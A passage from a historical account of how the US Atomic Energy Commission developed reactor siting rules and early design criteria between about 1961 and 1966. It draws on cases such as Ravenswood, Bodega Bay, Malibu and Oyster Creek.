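2. **The melt.** All the noble gases, such as xenon and krypton, escape into the containment. So do half of the halogens, the group that includes iodine, and 1 percent of the solids. Together they make up about 15 percent of the core's radioactivity. Half of the escaped iodine sticks to surfaces, which leaves 9.4 million curies of iodine-131 in the air.
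3. **The leak.** The containment loses 0.1 percent of its contents per day, at a constant rate. Most of the iodine-131 decays before it can get out, but about 108,000 curies escape.
4. **The weather.** The wind blows at one metre per second and never changes direction. Warm air above cooler air limits mixing, so the cloud stays concentrated. The staff expected the air to disperse a cloud this slowly 15 to 25 percent of the time in most of the country.
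5. **The dose.** A person on the centre line of the cloud breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day until it has passed.

The dose is then

D = K × R × Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

Q is the number of curies that escape, R is the breathing rate in cubic metres per second, and u is the wind speed. The two σ terms are the cloud's sideways and vertical spread, and K converts inhaled curies into dose. At 13.3 miles, the spread is about 500 metres sideways and 88 metres vertically. The person inhales 0.00018 curies of iodine-131, and K is 1.48 million rem per curie, so the dose is about 270 rem. Other iodine isotopes raise the total to just under 300 rem.

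The low population zone therefore extends 13.3 miles from the reactor. Adding a third of that distance gives a population centre distance of 17.7 miles. A similar calculation for the first two hours gives an exclusion distance of 0.88 miles. The old formula, which assumed no containment, would have required 12.2 miles.

Both spreads grow with distance, so the dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5. Swartout's limit of 150 rem would have moved the edge of the low population zone out by nearly eight miles, to about 21 miles, even though the choice between the two round numbers was arbitrary.

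DiNunno and colleagues thought their assumptions probably overstated the dose many times over. Better weather alone could lower it by a factor of 5 to 1,000, and a changing wind by 2 to 50. They also listed ways the method might be too optimistic. The total release into the containment could in theory be six times larger, and if the containment failed at the start, the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude". The method gives a cautious estimate of the dose from an accident in which the containment works, but doesn't estimate how likely the containment is to work.

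### The approved plants

DiNunno and colleagues compared their results with 15 reactors that companies or agencies had proposed or the AEC had already authorised. Eight of them show the range:

| Reactor | Heat output (megawatts) | Exclusion distance, calculated / actual (miles) | Population centre distance, calculated / actual (miles) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dresden, Illinois | 630 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 9.9 / 14.0 |
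| Indian Point, New York | 585 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 9.4 / 17.0 |
| Fermi, Michigan | 300 | 0.31 / 0.75 | 6.1 / 7.5 |
| Shippingport, Pennsylvania | 270 | 0.31 / 0.40 | 5.6 / 7.5 |
| Pathfinder, South Dakota | 203 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 4.6 / 3.5 |
| Pacific Gas and Electric, California | 202 | 0.29 / 0.25 | 4.6 / 3.0 |
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 2.0 / 20.0 |
| Piqua, Ohio | 48 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 1.8 / 27.0 |

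Ten of the 15 reactors met both distances, and five missed at least one. Northern States Power, which owned Pathfinder, had warned in its 1961 comments that some licensed plants might not meet the "arbitrary minimums". This record is more mixed than Mazuzan and Walker suggest. They discuss Dresden, Indian Point and Elk River, and conclude that the criteria were consistent with earlier decisions.

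Even the close matches are weak evidence that the distances were safe, because the staff wanted a method that would roughly reproduce current practice. They added the population centre distance partly because it fitted several existing projects. It was useful to put past judgments into a form that outsiders could read and check, but the staff had not tested whether those judgments were right.

### How much credit for equipment?

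Indian Point's exclusion distance was more than a third shorter than the calculated one. The staff believed the plant's unusual double containment made up for the difference, but Part 100 had no formula for substituting safeguards for distance. The American Standards Association's reactor committee had asked the AEC to work out how much distance each kind of safeguard could replace. The AEC instead left reviewers to decide which safeguards were "appropriate and adequate" to make up for a poor site.

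TID-14844 gave no credit for sprays that wash iodine out of the air or for filters that trap it, though it estimated that such equipment could cut the airborne iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. If reviewers accepted even a factor of 10, the same arithmetic would shrink the 1,500-megawatt reactor's low population zone from 13.3 miles to 2.9, and its distance from a city from 17.7 miles to 3.8, with the dose limits unchanged. Whether the reactor could go near a city would therefore depend on whether reviewers believed the equipment would work after a core had melted.

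Part 100 was also vague about the largest cities. Reactors might have to be farther from them, because small doses to many people could add up to serious harm, but the rule gave no figure. Silverman (1960), then chairman of the ACRS, had given an example figure of 4 million man-rems in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors*, counting the total dose to everyone exposed to more than one rem. Consolidated Edison had proposed a graph linking the permitted dose to the number of people at risk. The AEC promised to study the matter further.

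In December 1961 the ACRS told Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), that reviewers would still need judgment to assess safeguards, materials, and the competence of designers and operators. It was content with the final version partly because the AEC could update TID-14844 as experience grew. The text of Part 100 on FindLaw, a legal reference site, still refers applicants to the version of TID-14844 dated 23 March 1962.

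## 1962–1966: reactors proposed in cities and near earthquake faults

Part 100 let a company make up for a poor site with engineered safeguards, but the AEC had not worked out how much equipment was enough. It had to consider the question in December 1962, when one company proposed a reactor in the middle of New York City and another proposed one beside the San Andreas fault. Neither was built, but the AEC gave other companies permits for sites that also fell short of the guidelines.

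Reviewers who decide each case on its facts should reach different answers when the facts differ. Case-by-case review in this record was therefore inconsistent only where differences between the sites don't explain the different outcomes.

### Ravenswood

Consolidated Edison applied on 10 December 1962 to build the Ravenswood plant on the East River in Queens, half a mile from the Queensboro Bridge and about a mile and a half from the United Nations. It would have produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity, partly using heat from oil-fired superheaters. The largest nuclear plants then running produced less than 300. The company mainly wanted to save on transmission lines, which cost it about $3 million a mile in the city because many had to go underground.

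For a reactor of this size, the method in TID-14844 gave an exclusion distance of one mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a population centre distance of 21.5 miles. The proposed exclusion area measured 675 by 550 feet. About three million people lived within five miles, and the daytime population was five million.

Consolidated Edison therefore had to rely on the containment. It proposed a concrete dome seven feet thick, with two steel liners set two feet apart and porous concrete between them. Pumps would keep the gap below atmospheric pressure and return any leakage inside. The company argued that nothing would escape even if the whole core melted.

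The staff reviewed the containment first, since there was little point in studying the rest of the plant if it failed. In August 1963 they asked how the company would measure leaks, monitor where pipes passed through the walls, and filter radioactive material from the air. The staff's computer models of accidents gave doses above the limits in Part 100, even with every safeguard working as planned. They concluded that the site needed a "guaranteed essentially zero release", and they saw no way to demonstrate one. Members of an ACRS subcommittee separately agreed that radioactivity could bypass the double containment by many paths, and that even a very small release might be intolerable there.

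Harland Forbes, the company's chairman, objected to this kind of reasoning, saying that "either these plants are safe to build or they're not", whether an accident would affect 500 people or five million. That would be a good objection if reviewers believed an accident was impossible, but the AEC had never claimed that. A few hundred people are much easier to evacuate than a few million. In a 1965 paper, the staff assumed that the worst accident would do about as much harm from 20 or 30 miles outside a city as from inside it. They worried more about smaller, more likely accidents, whose radioactivity would disperse in open country but could seriously threaten people in a city.

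Residents had organised against the plant, the city council had held a hearing on a bill to ban it, and David Lilienthal, a former AEC chairman, had told Congress he would not dream of living in Queens beside a large reactor. The current chairman, Glenn Seaborg, replied in a speech that he would live next door to a modern nuclear plant. Lilienthal accused him of prejudging the application, but the AEC staff were already leaning against approving it.

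Consolidated Edison withdrew its application for the Ravenswood reactor on 3 January 1964, saying it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. The reported price was 0.5 to 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.65 to 0.7 cents from Ravenswood, but it excluded the cost of new transmission lines into the city. An ACRS member noticed that the company had given the cost of such lines as its reason for building in Queens. The reviewers' doubts, which the company had heard in private meetings, probably influenced its decision considerably. Because the company withdrew, the AEC never ruled on whether a reactor could be built in a city.

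### Bodega Bay

The Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) applied on 28 December 1962 to build a 325-megawatt plant on Bodega Head, about fifty miles northwest of San Francisco. Few people lived there, but the site was only about 1,000 feet from the edge of the San Andreas fault zone, where the 1906 San Francisco earthquake had occurred. Part 100 advised a distance of at least a quarter of a mile, or 1,320 feet, from an active fault. The staff considered the shortfall of about 320 feet minor.

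An earthquake can damage a plant by shaking it or by displacement, in which the ground on either side of a fault moves and carries part of the foundation with it. Engineers understood how to design for shaking but had no proven way to design for displacement.

The AEC employed no geologists or seismologists, so its reviewers depended on consultants and other agencies. The ACRS's *Report on Bodega Bay Atomic Park* (1963) accepted the earthquake design on condition that excavation confirmed there was no active fault under the reactor and turbine buildings. PG&E could excavate without a permit and had already started.

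The plant's opponents had first organised to protect the scenery, but they concentrated on safety because the AEC did not consider scenery. They brought in the seismologist Pierre Saint-Amand, who visited the pit in April 1963 and reported a major fault. PG&E denied it. In early September, a geologist from the U.S. Geological Survey and one of PG&E's own consultants found a fault there that ran into the bedrock. Experts disagreed about whether it was active. The Survey's geologists could not estimate when it had last moved. Two Berkeley geologists who had initially opposed the site examined it and saw no reasonable objection.

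The AEC's *Bodega Head Nuclear Power Plant* (1964), a staff report to the ACRS for its October meeting, shows how widely estimates of shaking and ground displacement differed. PG&E's consultants expected a peak ground acceleration of at most 0.33 g, about a third of gravity, and no more than a few inches of displacement. The U.S. Coast and Geodetic Survey recommended designing for peaks of 1.0 g and up to two and a half feet of displacement. The Geological Survey wanted the design to allow for three feet.

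PG&E still thought such an earthquake was not credible, but it produced a design meant to withstand one. The reactor building would stand on a bed of selected sand, in a pit with three feet of clearance on every side. Flexible pipes and wiring would connect it to the other buildings. If the ground moved, the building might tilt or turn, but the company expected it to stay leaktight. Nathan Newmark, an engineering professor advising the staff, agreed that this could work if PG&E solved several problems, especially how to make the main pipes flexible without letting them vibrate too much.

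In their October report, the staff called the design "technically feasible" and thought a release of fission products quite unlikely. They acknowledged that nobody could test the finished building in a large earthquake. But that was true of every reactor with a special earthquake design, and the AEC had accepted the uncertainty at the others. The staff left open the policy question of whether a company should build beside an active fault if it could build elsewhere.

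The ACRS approved the plant in a letter of 20 October 1964. A week later, the AEC published the letter together with the staff's opposite conclusion, that Bodega Head was unsuitable "at the present state of our knowledge". The lack of a test was now decisive for the staff, who did not think a large reactor should be a "pioneering construction effort based on unverified engineering principles".

The staff had known about the testing problem when they wrote the earlier report. The displacement that worried them was still three feet, and PG&E still proposed to use the sand to handle it. But the staff had changed how much remaining doubt they would accept. The reasonable assurance standard included no figure to check this against, and the staff conceded that reasonable people could differ.

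Three days later PG&E withdrew. PG&E (1964) described the staff's doubt as a minority view but said it was enough to end the project. The governor of California had also just urged the company to go elsewhere. PG&E had spent $4 million and dug a hole 73 feet deep.

The trade magazine *Electrical World* complained that the AEC had damaged public confidence by airing an internal disagreement, and that the industry deserved one clear technical answer. A reply drafted for Seaborg's signature said that three groups reviewed each plant independently, so they would sometimes disagree, and that some safety questions had no clear-cut technical answer. This was a fair defence of publishing both opinions, but it offered little help to the next company with a site near a fault, particularly since the ACRS had written that PG&E's earthquake figures "should not be construed as precedents for use elsewhere".

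### Malibu

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had been looking for a reactor site for years. The ACRS's *Report on Large Power Reactor Sites* (April 1962) found two coastal sites unsuitable for the designs on offer. The committee insisted on "proved" safeguards because neither site could meet the distance guidelines. Six months later, its *Report on City of Los Angeles Water and Power Department* (1962) accepted the more western site, almost certainly the one later proposed at Malibu, for either type of reactor with adequate containment. Westinghouse's pressurised water design now had a double containment with porous concrete between the walls, which the committee judged adequate. Consolidated Edison proposed much the same arrangement at Ravenswood two months later.

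Nobody had yet shown that such a containment would work at a large power plant. The ACRS still called it "novel" in its *Report on City of Los Angeles* (1964), when it approved a reactor producing 1,473 megawatts of heat at Corral Canyon, 29 miles west of the city. The committee had been told that the site had no active faults. The design allowed for shaking of 0.3 g and tsunami flooding to 50 feet above sea level, but not specifically for ground displacement. The committee repeated its approval in its *Report on City of Los Angeles* (1965), after two federal surveys had completed their reports. The staff also supported the plant.

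The Geological Survey's investigators had called the probability of displacement over the next fifty years "very low". The staff worried that the Survey had used similar language about Bodega Head, a site they believed the Survey considered much more dangerous, so they asked it to use the word "negligible" instead. Survey officials agreed, although the investigators had reservations, and a later report explained that "negligible" meant "very low". The staff may have been trying to clarify a real difference between the sites. But they had asked their expert source to reword a finding they were relying on, and opponents used this at the hearing to attack their objectivity.

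Those opponents included the county, a citizens' group, a land company and the comedian Bob Hope, who owned neighbouring land. The land company hired Barclay Kamb, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology. Kamb accepted the Survey's data but concluded that earthquakes were likely to cause major displacement at or near the site. The licensing board opened its hearing in March 1965 and soon asked the utility to dig further. A new 250-foot trench revealed a displacement that the utility called insignificant and its opponents found ominous. The board sat for a record 41 days and heard more than sixty witnesses.

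On 14 July 1966 the board ruled that the utility had to redesign the plant to withstand ground displacement before it could get a construction permit. The utility accepted the ruling, but the staff appealed to the commissioners. They cited estimates that the ground there had not moved for at least 10,000 years, and accused the board of demanding absolute assurance. The commissioners upheld the board's ruling in March 1967. Commissioner James Ramey remarked that 10,000 years was not very long in geological time. The utility worked slowly on a new design and ended its contract with Westinghouse in June 1970, without building the plant.

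### Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre

Two other companies won permits in early 1964 for large reactors that depended on engineered safeguards. Connecticut Yankee's reactor at Haddam Neck would produce the same amount of heat as the Malibu reactor. The ACRS acknowledged in its *Report on Proposed Haddam-Neck Site for Connecticut Yankee Atomic Power Company* (1963) that the site did not meet the distance criteria, but accepted it on condition that the plant had adequate containment and "one or more" of the proposed safeguards, without specifying which. The AEC issued the permit in April 1964.

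The reactor proposed for San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, would produce 1,210 megawatts of heat about two and a half miles from San Clemente, a town of 10,000. Without credit for safeguards, scaling the TID-14844 figures to this power gives a low population zone extending about 11.5 miles, well past the town. In its *Report on San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station, Unit No. 1* (1963), the ACRS gave weight to the wind, which blew towards the town at most a few percent of the time. It also relied on equipment to inject water into the core, spray the containment and clean its air. The committee warned that the injection system "must perform as proposed" for the company's assumption of a low release to hold.

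San Onofre got its permit in February 1964. That November, in a general report on engineered safeguards, the ACRS questioned whether core sprays and safety injection systems would work in an accident. If the application had come a year later, the committee might well have given the injection system less credit.

### How much the sites explain

| Plant | People nearby | Ground | Main safeguards | Decision |
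|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravenswood | 3 million within 5 miles at night | Not a main issue | Double containment, water injection, sprays | Staff and ACRS expressed doubts; company withdrew, January 1964 |
| Bodega Bay | Few; San Francisco 50 miles away | 1,000 feet from the San Andreas fault zone; fault in the pit | Pressure-suppression containment on a sand base | ACRS for, staff against; company withdrew, October 1964 |
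| Malibu | Los Angeles 29 miles away | 40 miles from the San Andreas fault; disputed faults nearby | Double containment, water injection, sprays | ACRS and staff for; board required a redesign, July 1966 |
| Connecticut Yankee | Too close for the distance criteria | Not a main issue | Containment and at least one other safeguard | ACRS and staff for; permit, April 1964 |
| San Onofre | Town of 10,000 at 2.5 miles | Little seismic activity found | Steel containment, water injection, sprays, air cleaning | ACRS and staff for; permit, February 1964 |

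Ravenswood is poor evidence that reviewers were inconsistent. The ACRS accepted much the same containment at Malibu, but a small leak there would have reached far fewer people than one in Queens. A reviewer could therefore trust the equipment equally at both sites and still reject Ravenswood.

The staff opposed the Bodega Bay plant, which was designed for three feet of displacement, and then supported the Malibu plant, which was not specifically designed for any. That makes sense only if displacement was much less likely at Malibu. There was some reason to think so, since the San Andreas fault was 40 miles from Malibu and practically next to Bodega Head. But one of the Survey's Bodega geologists had told the staff that the chance of the ground rupturing at Bodega Head was "very low". The difference in risk was probably real, but nobody had measured it well enough to justify such firm and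 opposite conclusions.

The staff were not consistent about unproven equipment either. At Bodega Bay they refused to rely on a sand base that nobody could test, yet at other plants they accepted emergency cooling that nobody had tried under full accident conditions. There was a reason to treat the sand base more cautiously, since engineers can measure how much a containment leaks and run a pump, but can't easily reproduce a three-foot shift under a reactor building. That difference gave no reason to assume that the emergency cooling would work.

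Some of the disagreement clearly came from the reviewers rather than the sites. The ACRS and the staff reviewed the same design for Bodega Bay, with much of the same expert advice, and reached different conclusions. At Malibu the board rejected the staff's reading of the evidence. The more cautious view prevailed in both cases, so an applicant could satisfy two of the three groups and still lose its plant. In 1956, by contrast, the commissioners had let the Fermi reactor go ahead despite the ACRS's doubts.

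Timing and opposition explain much of the contrast between Malibu and San Onofre. Experts described the seismic conditions at the two sites in similar terms, but neither the AEC nor anyone at the San Onofre hearing raised displacement. The site was on a Marine Corps base, away from most homes, and only two people objected to the plant. By the time Kamb's report made displacement a major issue at Malibu, San Onofre already had its permit. When the owners wanted to add two reactors after a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles, a long-dormant fault within a mile of the site and newly found faults offshore caused concern. The AEC suggested much stronger protection against shaking than the first unit had. This doesn't prove that the first unit was unsafe, but its reviewers had asked fewer questions than the Malibu board did.

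The opposition contributed to technical review as well as distorting it. Wealthy landowners could pay for a geologist, which was unfair to towns that couldn't, but his evidence was still relevant. In 1963 the AEC had reason to favor approving Bodega Bay, because it had few reactor orders and was citing the plant to Congress as a sign of progress, yet its staff still came out against it. By 1967 orders were plentiful, so the commissioners had less to lose by being strict about Malibu.

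These disputes led the AEC to write guidelines for sites near faults. In their November 1966 draft, the staff proposed to treat a fault as inactive if it had not moved for 10,000 years, the period they had used at Malibu. After other agencies commented, the staff revised the test to count one movement within 35,000 years, or two within 500,000, as a sign of activity. The AEC published a later version for comment in November 1971 and added the criteria to its regulations in 1973. They are separate from the General Design Criteria, which cover earthquakes in one broad criterion on natural phenomena.

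### The unwritten limit on city reactors

The AEC did not write down its policy on cities. In January 1965 Boston Edison told the commissioners that it wanted to build a 600-megawatt plant at its Edgar site, nine miles from the centre of Boston. Price thought it would be kinder and cheaper to tell utilities the AEC's position before they prepared full applications. His staff drafted a public statement excluding large cities until engineers had more experience with the new safeguards. The staff guessed that this would take about ten years. Ramey thought four or five years might be enough.

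The commissioners would not issue a ban on reactors in cities. The ACRS also opposed a ban, because it wanted to stay flexible and encourage better designs. It suggested that cities should get only reactors closely resembling ones with a good operating record. The AEC's reactor development division worried about the public image of nuclear safety. The AEC also wanted Congress to extend the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law under which the government insured the public and plant owners against a major accident. If reactors were safe enough for cities, members of Congress might ask why the insurance was necessary, but if they were not, the industry would have trouble explaining why they were safe elsewhere.

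So the staff conveyed the policy in meetings. In January 1966 Richard Doan, the head of reactor licensing, told Boston Edison that he did not expect his staff to approve the Edgar site until there was more experience with engineered safeguards. He added that nobody at the AEC wanted to say officially that large reactors in cities were unacceptable. The company moved its project to Plymouth. In March Clifford Beck came closer to stating the policy publicly when he told an industry symposium that a large city reactor had little chance of approval in the near future.

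Later that year, while reviewing a second reactor at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, the staff decided to oppose any large reactor at a site with more people around it than Indian Point had. They applied this limit to a proposed plant at Burlington, New Jersey, between Trenton and Philadelphia. The ACRS unanimously found the site unsuitable, but at Price's suggestion it told the company only that it could not see how to endorse the existing proposal. The company chose another site, and again there was no formal refusal for others to read.

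Anyone who knew about the benchmark could apply it easily. Indian Point had 1,080 people within one mile and about 155,500 within ten. The Edgar site had 6,000 within one mile and a million within ten, roughly six times as many at both distances. If the AEC had published even a temporary limit of this kind, Boston Edison could have seen the problem from a census table and avoided a year of meetings.

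But a company near the limit would have learned less, because the staff had no fixed way to weigh people one mile away against people ten miles away. Zion, Illinois, where a utility applied in 1967 to build two reactors, had almost the same population as Indian Point within four miles but nearly 30 percent more within ten. The staff accepted the site, asked for charcoal filters like those at Indian Point, and began using Zion as a benchmark too. A utility could learn from these cases roughly where it might build, but not how many more nearby residents an extra safeguard would allow, or what operating record would persuade the AEC to allow reactors in cities.

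## 1964–1965: the Oyster Creek ruling and the first 27 criteria

The AEC's policy on building reactors near cities was unwritten, so companies didn't know where they could build. A dispute over a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, showed that they also couldn't be sure how much of a design they had to finish before starting construction.

Jersey Central Power and Light wanted to build a General Electric boiling water reactor at Oyster Creek that would produce 1,600 megawatts of heat and 515 megawatts of electricity. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards submitted its report on 28 August 1964 (ACRS, 1968), and both the committee and the AEC staff found the application satisfactory. In October the company went before a licensing board chaired by Samuel Jensch, an AEC hearing examiner. Its technical members were Charles Winters of Union Carbide and Lawrence Quarles, the dean of engineering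 at the University of Virginia.

On 4 December the board granted a provisional construction permit but refused to find that the plant could run safely at 1,600 megawatts. It gave the company 180 days to supply more information about the core, the containment, the cooling of the containment's water pool and several other features. It also wanted to see, in private and within 60 days, the parts of the company's contract with General Electric that divided responsibility for safety and design.

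### The board's doubts

The New Jersey Scientists' Committee for Public Information (1965) quoted much of the board's reasoning in a protest letter to Seaborg. The board thought the proposed power level and safety equipment left "little margin for errors" in design, construction, maintenance or operation. It wrote that "too many substantial factors are unresolved" for an unqualified permit.

The board also suspected that this had happened because the designers at Oyster Creek were trying to lower the plant's cost per kilowatt, the figure utilities used to compare plants. A designer could lower it by spending less on safety equipment or by getting more power from the same plant, and the board suspected they had done both. It believed they had pushed the power to the limit of "present day prudence", if not beyond. It reasoned that at some point the accumulated uncertainties became too great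 to support a finding of safety.

It worried that the same economic pressure would continue once the plant was running. When asked at the hearing whether the engineer in charge of radiation protection could shut the plant down in an emergency, the company had hesitated to give him that authority.

The scientists asked why a board with such doubts had granted a permit. They had picked the passages that suited their case, but the question was reasonable, and the board admitted it had considered a refusal. It had compromised by letting the company build while the board kept control of the case. Murphy called this the only complete solution to a basic problem with the hearings. A board had to rule on an unfinished design, and because the second hearing was optional, it might never learn whether the missing information turned out as expected.

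### The protests

The regulatory staff, who were responsible for reviewing the plant's safety, asked the commissioners to overrule the board's demand for more safety information. The company and General Electric supported the request. Price said the board had asked for details that the AEC had never required at this stage, including some it had never required at any stage. General Electric complained that the board had changed the "existing ground rules".

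Neither company expected much trouble meeting the conditions. In its *Applicant's Reply to Petition for Review by AEC Regulatory Staff*, Jersey Central Power & Light called them "onerous" but said it was going ahead with construction under the permit the AEC had issued on 15 December. General Electric's *Statement of Position*, filed in January 1965, expressed complete confidence that the conditions could be met, though the company was more worried about the precedent.

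William Kennedy and Eugene Maher (1965), lawyers for General Electric, set out the technical case in their *Statement on the Review of the Initial Decision*. The main dispute was over the burnout ratio, which compares the heat flow at which the fuel would overheat with the heat flow it carries. General Electric's criterion was a ratio of at least 1.5, even during a transient (a temporary disturbance in the plant's operation). At steady full power the ratio would be at least 2.15. The reactor would shut down automatically if its instruments showed power at 1.2 times the normal maximum. If the heat flow also rose by 20 percent, the ratio would fall to about 1.8. The board was concerned that measurement errors might use up the margin between 1.8 and 1.5.

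Kennedy and Maher replied that a brief rise in power was not the same as running steadily at the higher level, and that the calculations were cautious. No General Electric reactor had come near the condition in question. But their evidence came from only about nine and a half reactor-years of boiling water operation, and Oyster Creek would produce about two and a half times as much heat as the company's Dresden plant.

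They had a better argument about timing. Pressure vessels and coolant pumps took so long to make that engineers had to fix the size of the core 18 to 24 months before the details of the fuel. The engineers could still improve the margin later, for example by changing the number and diameter of the fuel rods or adding an automatic control, but they could not finish that work in 180 days. According to Kennedy and Maher, the worst result of missing the criterion would be a shorter core life.

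This sensibly described how engineers design a reactor, but it did not address Justice Douglas's old worry about demanding changes after a company had spent its money.

General Electric was less consistent about written rules. In January it had argued that the AEC should make any change to its procedure by regulation, after hearing from the industry. In March its lawyers wrote that regulations "could not" spell out exactly how much design detail a permit required. If the lawyers were right, somebody had to judge each case, and Congress had put technical experts on the boards partly to do that.

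### The commissioners' answer

In February the commissioners ruled that the board had the authority to impose its conditions, and agreed to consider only whether it had abused its discretion. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Opinion and Order* also pointed to a change in the rules that weakened the protests. The AEC itself had tightened the rules in December 1962, two years before the board's decision. The rule in the Fermi case had required reasonable assurance only about a facility "of the general type proposed". The new rule required a company to describe its proposed design, including the principal engineering criteria, and the assurance had to cover that particular facility.

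The commissioners upheld the board in May 1965. According to Walker, they agreed with the staff that a company did not need a complete design to get a permit, but said boards should have "considerable discretion". They suggested that "more detailed guidance" on what an application should contain would prevent similar disputes.

Later boards did not have the same freedom. According to Murphy, the regulations made clear by 1968 that a board lost its authority over a case once it had granted the permit. In 1965 another board had already accepted, with misgivings, that it had to reach a final decision on the information available. Most boards followed its example, so they insisted on a fairly complete "reference design" before they ruled.

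Jersey Central sent the Oyster Creek board its extra design report in June 1965. In October the company's lawyer, George Trowbridge, wrote that the cooling systems described in it were no longer final. General Electric had done more work on how water reacts with hot metal in a damaged core, giving off heat and hydrogen. It now assumed a somewhat larger and faster reaction than in its original accident analysis, and proposed changes to the core spray and containment cooling to handle it.

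Both sides could have claimed this as support. The cooling design was unsettled, as the board had said, and General Electric had been right that its engineers would find and correct problems as they went along. The report written to meet the 180-day deadline covered a design that the company might have to replace within months.

### The Mitchell Panel

While the Oyster Creek petition was pending, the AEC appointed seven people to study how it could simplify licensing. Commissioner Ramey had suggested the review, and William Mitchell, a former general counsel of the AEC, chaired it. The Regulatory Review Panel's *Report to the Atomic Energy Commission* (1965), submitted on 14 July, lists the other members:

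- Manson Benedict, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- Roger Coe, a vice president of Yankee Atomic Electric
- Emerson Jones, the president of the consulting firm Technical Management
- C. Rogers McCullough, who had chaired the ACRS during the Fermi dispute and now worked for Nuclear Utility Services
- James Young, the General Electric vice president who ran its atomic products division
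- Walter Zinn, a vice president of the reactor maker Combustion Engineering

Walker describes every panel member except Benedict as a senior employee of, or consultant to, nuclear utilities or manufacturers. They knew the licensing process well, but mostly from the applicant's side. Young's company was asking the commissioners to overrule the Oyster Creek board at the time, and his panel later recommended that boards stop making independent technical reviews.

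The panel found that even the fastest applicants had needed about a year to get a construction permit. The applicant spent nearly four months preparing its safety report, the staff and the ACRS took another four to review it, and holding the hearing and issuing the permit took four and a half. A utility therefore had to choose a nuclear plant a year earlier than one that burned coal or oil. The panel wanted to cut the time to about six months.

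Written criteria might shorten the preparation and the review, but the hearing was the longest step. The panel proposed that boards decide within 15 days of an uncontested hearing and 45 days of a contested one. It also wanted Congress to let the ACRS choose which applications to review, so the committee could concentrate on new problems. The panel feared that the AEC would otherwise need a staff of thousands as orders grew.

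The panel did not think the AEC was approving unsafe reactors. It had "every confidence that the public interest is being protected" and thought the staff had done a "remarkable job". But its task was to study policies and decision-making, so it was praising how the reviewers worked, and that praise was not a substitute for rechecking the plants they had approved.

The panel complained that applicants could not tell what the reviewers wanted. The regulations described the contents of an application very broadly, while a draft AEC guide from 1962 called for far too much information. Companies responded with huge documents, much of them irrelevant to safety, which the staff then had to read. The panel named Oyster Creek, Bodega Bay and Malibu among the cases that showed a need for clarity.

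It called for criteria and standards that would set the minimum a plant had to meet, starting with the types of reactor that companies were ordering most. Walker lists five benefits that the panel expected:

1. The industry would know what the AEC expected.
2. The AEC would find applications easier to evaluate.
3. Witnesses at public hearings would have a framework for their testimony.
4. Boards could limit "harassment by intervenors which is not based on relevant grounds".
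5. The public would have more confidence in licensing.

The fourth benefit was doubtful. A list of criteria could help a chairman exclude an argument about scenery, but it could also give opponents an official test that a plant might fail. The Atomic Industrial Forum had worried about this when it commented on the draft site criteria in 1961.

The fifth also depended on what bothered the public. The panel wanted to use hearings to improve people's impression of the staff, but the New Jersey scientists had more practical complaints. They wrote that interested parties had received the technical details of Oyster Creek only shortly before the hearing, and that copies of some documents cost $70 or more. General criteria would not have solved either problem.

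Murphy thought the panel had exaggerated the problem. He knew of no board that had tried to redo all the staff's work. After the panel reported, the AEC told boards in uncontested cases to test whether the staff's review was adequate. Murphy objected that a board might find the review adequate and still conclude, on a close question, that the staff had reached the wrong answer. Under the new instructions it would have to approve the plant anyway. He accepted that a third full review was impractical, but he wanted boards to keep asking whether the staff were right.

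### From 33 criteria to 27

The staff had started drafting criteria before the panel reported, partly because of the Oyster Creek dispute and partly because they expected more applications and knew in advance what the panel would say. Ramey encouraged the staff because he thought criteria would speed up licensing and make reactors near cities more acceptable. Price expected the criteria to be most useful to manufacturers.

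By May 1965 the staff had 33 general criteria. A company could choose how to meet each one, but would have to supply enough technical data to convince the staff that its design did so. Under the first criterion, structures and equipment had to keep working through "the most severe earthquakes, flooding conditions, winds, ice, and other natural phenomena anticipated" at the site during the plant's life.

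This called for designers to consider floods and ice as well as earthquakes, and for equipment to keep working, not just survive. But it would not have settled the argument over Bodega Bay, where the experts had disagreed about how severe an earthquake to anticipate.

Another criterion required at least two independent cooling systems if a plant needed engineered safeguards to keep its containment from rupturing. This was easier to check, since a reviewer could at least count the systems. It was harder to decide how much heat they had to remove, because that depended on the accident the designer assumed, and General Electric would change its answer at Oyster Creek a few months later. The emphasis on containment reflected the fact that reviewers in early 1965 still expected it to hold even if the core melted.

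Other criteria covered reactions between metal and water, fragments thrown out by an accident, sudden increases in power, radiation exposure, and loss of electricity to safety equipment. Reviewers had been asking about many of these hazards for years. For example, the ACRS had discussed flying fragments in its 1960 letter on reactor sites, and the Oyster Creek board had asked about containment cooling. The staff had mostly written down principles they already used, so the list contained little new for an experienced manufacturer, but a company that had never applied before could now read them without going through a review first.

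Some ACRS members thought the criteria premature or incomplete, and others saw them as platitudes that stated good aims without helping anyone achieve them. The committee still called the draft "a good beginning" and helped improve the wording. Most members thought it would be of some use to newcomers and would give reviewers a clearer framework.

The staff combined and rewrote the criteria into 27 after what Price called a "long and tedious process" of reaching agreement with the committee. The commissioners approved them on 10 November 1965, and the AEC released them for comment on 22 November. The staff warned that the criteria might not suit unusual designs and that deciding whether a plant met them would still require engineering judgment. They also wrote in the preamble that "additional criteria will be needed for evaluation of a detailed design", a passage the Advisory Committee on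 Reactor Safeguards quoted in a 1967 letter to Price. The AEC nevertheless offered the draft to companies as "interim guidance".

The criteria covered what a finished plant should be able to do, but not how much of the design a company had to complete before it got a permit, which had been the issue at Oyster Creek. The AEC addressed that separately in August 1966, when it proposed minimum contents for applications. A company would have to describe the plant's materials, general layout and approximate dimensions in enough detail to provide "reasonable assurance" that the final design would conform to its stated design bases. This was more specific than the old rule, but a board could still disagree with the staff about how much detail was enough.

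### The comments

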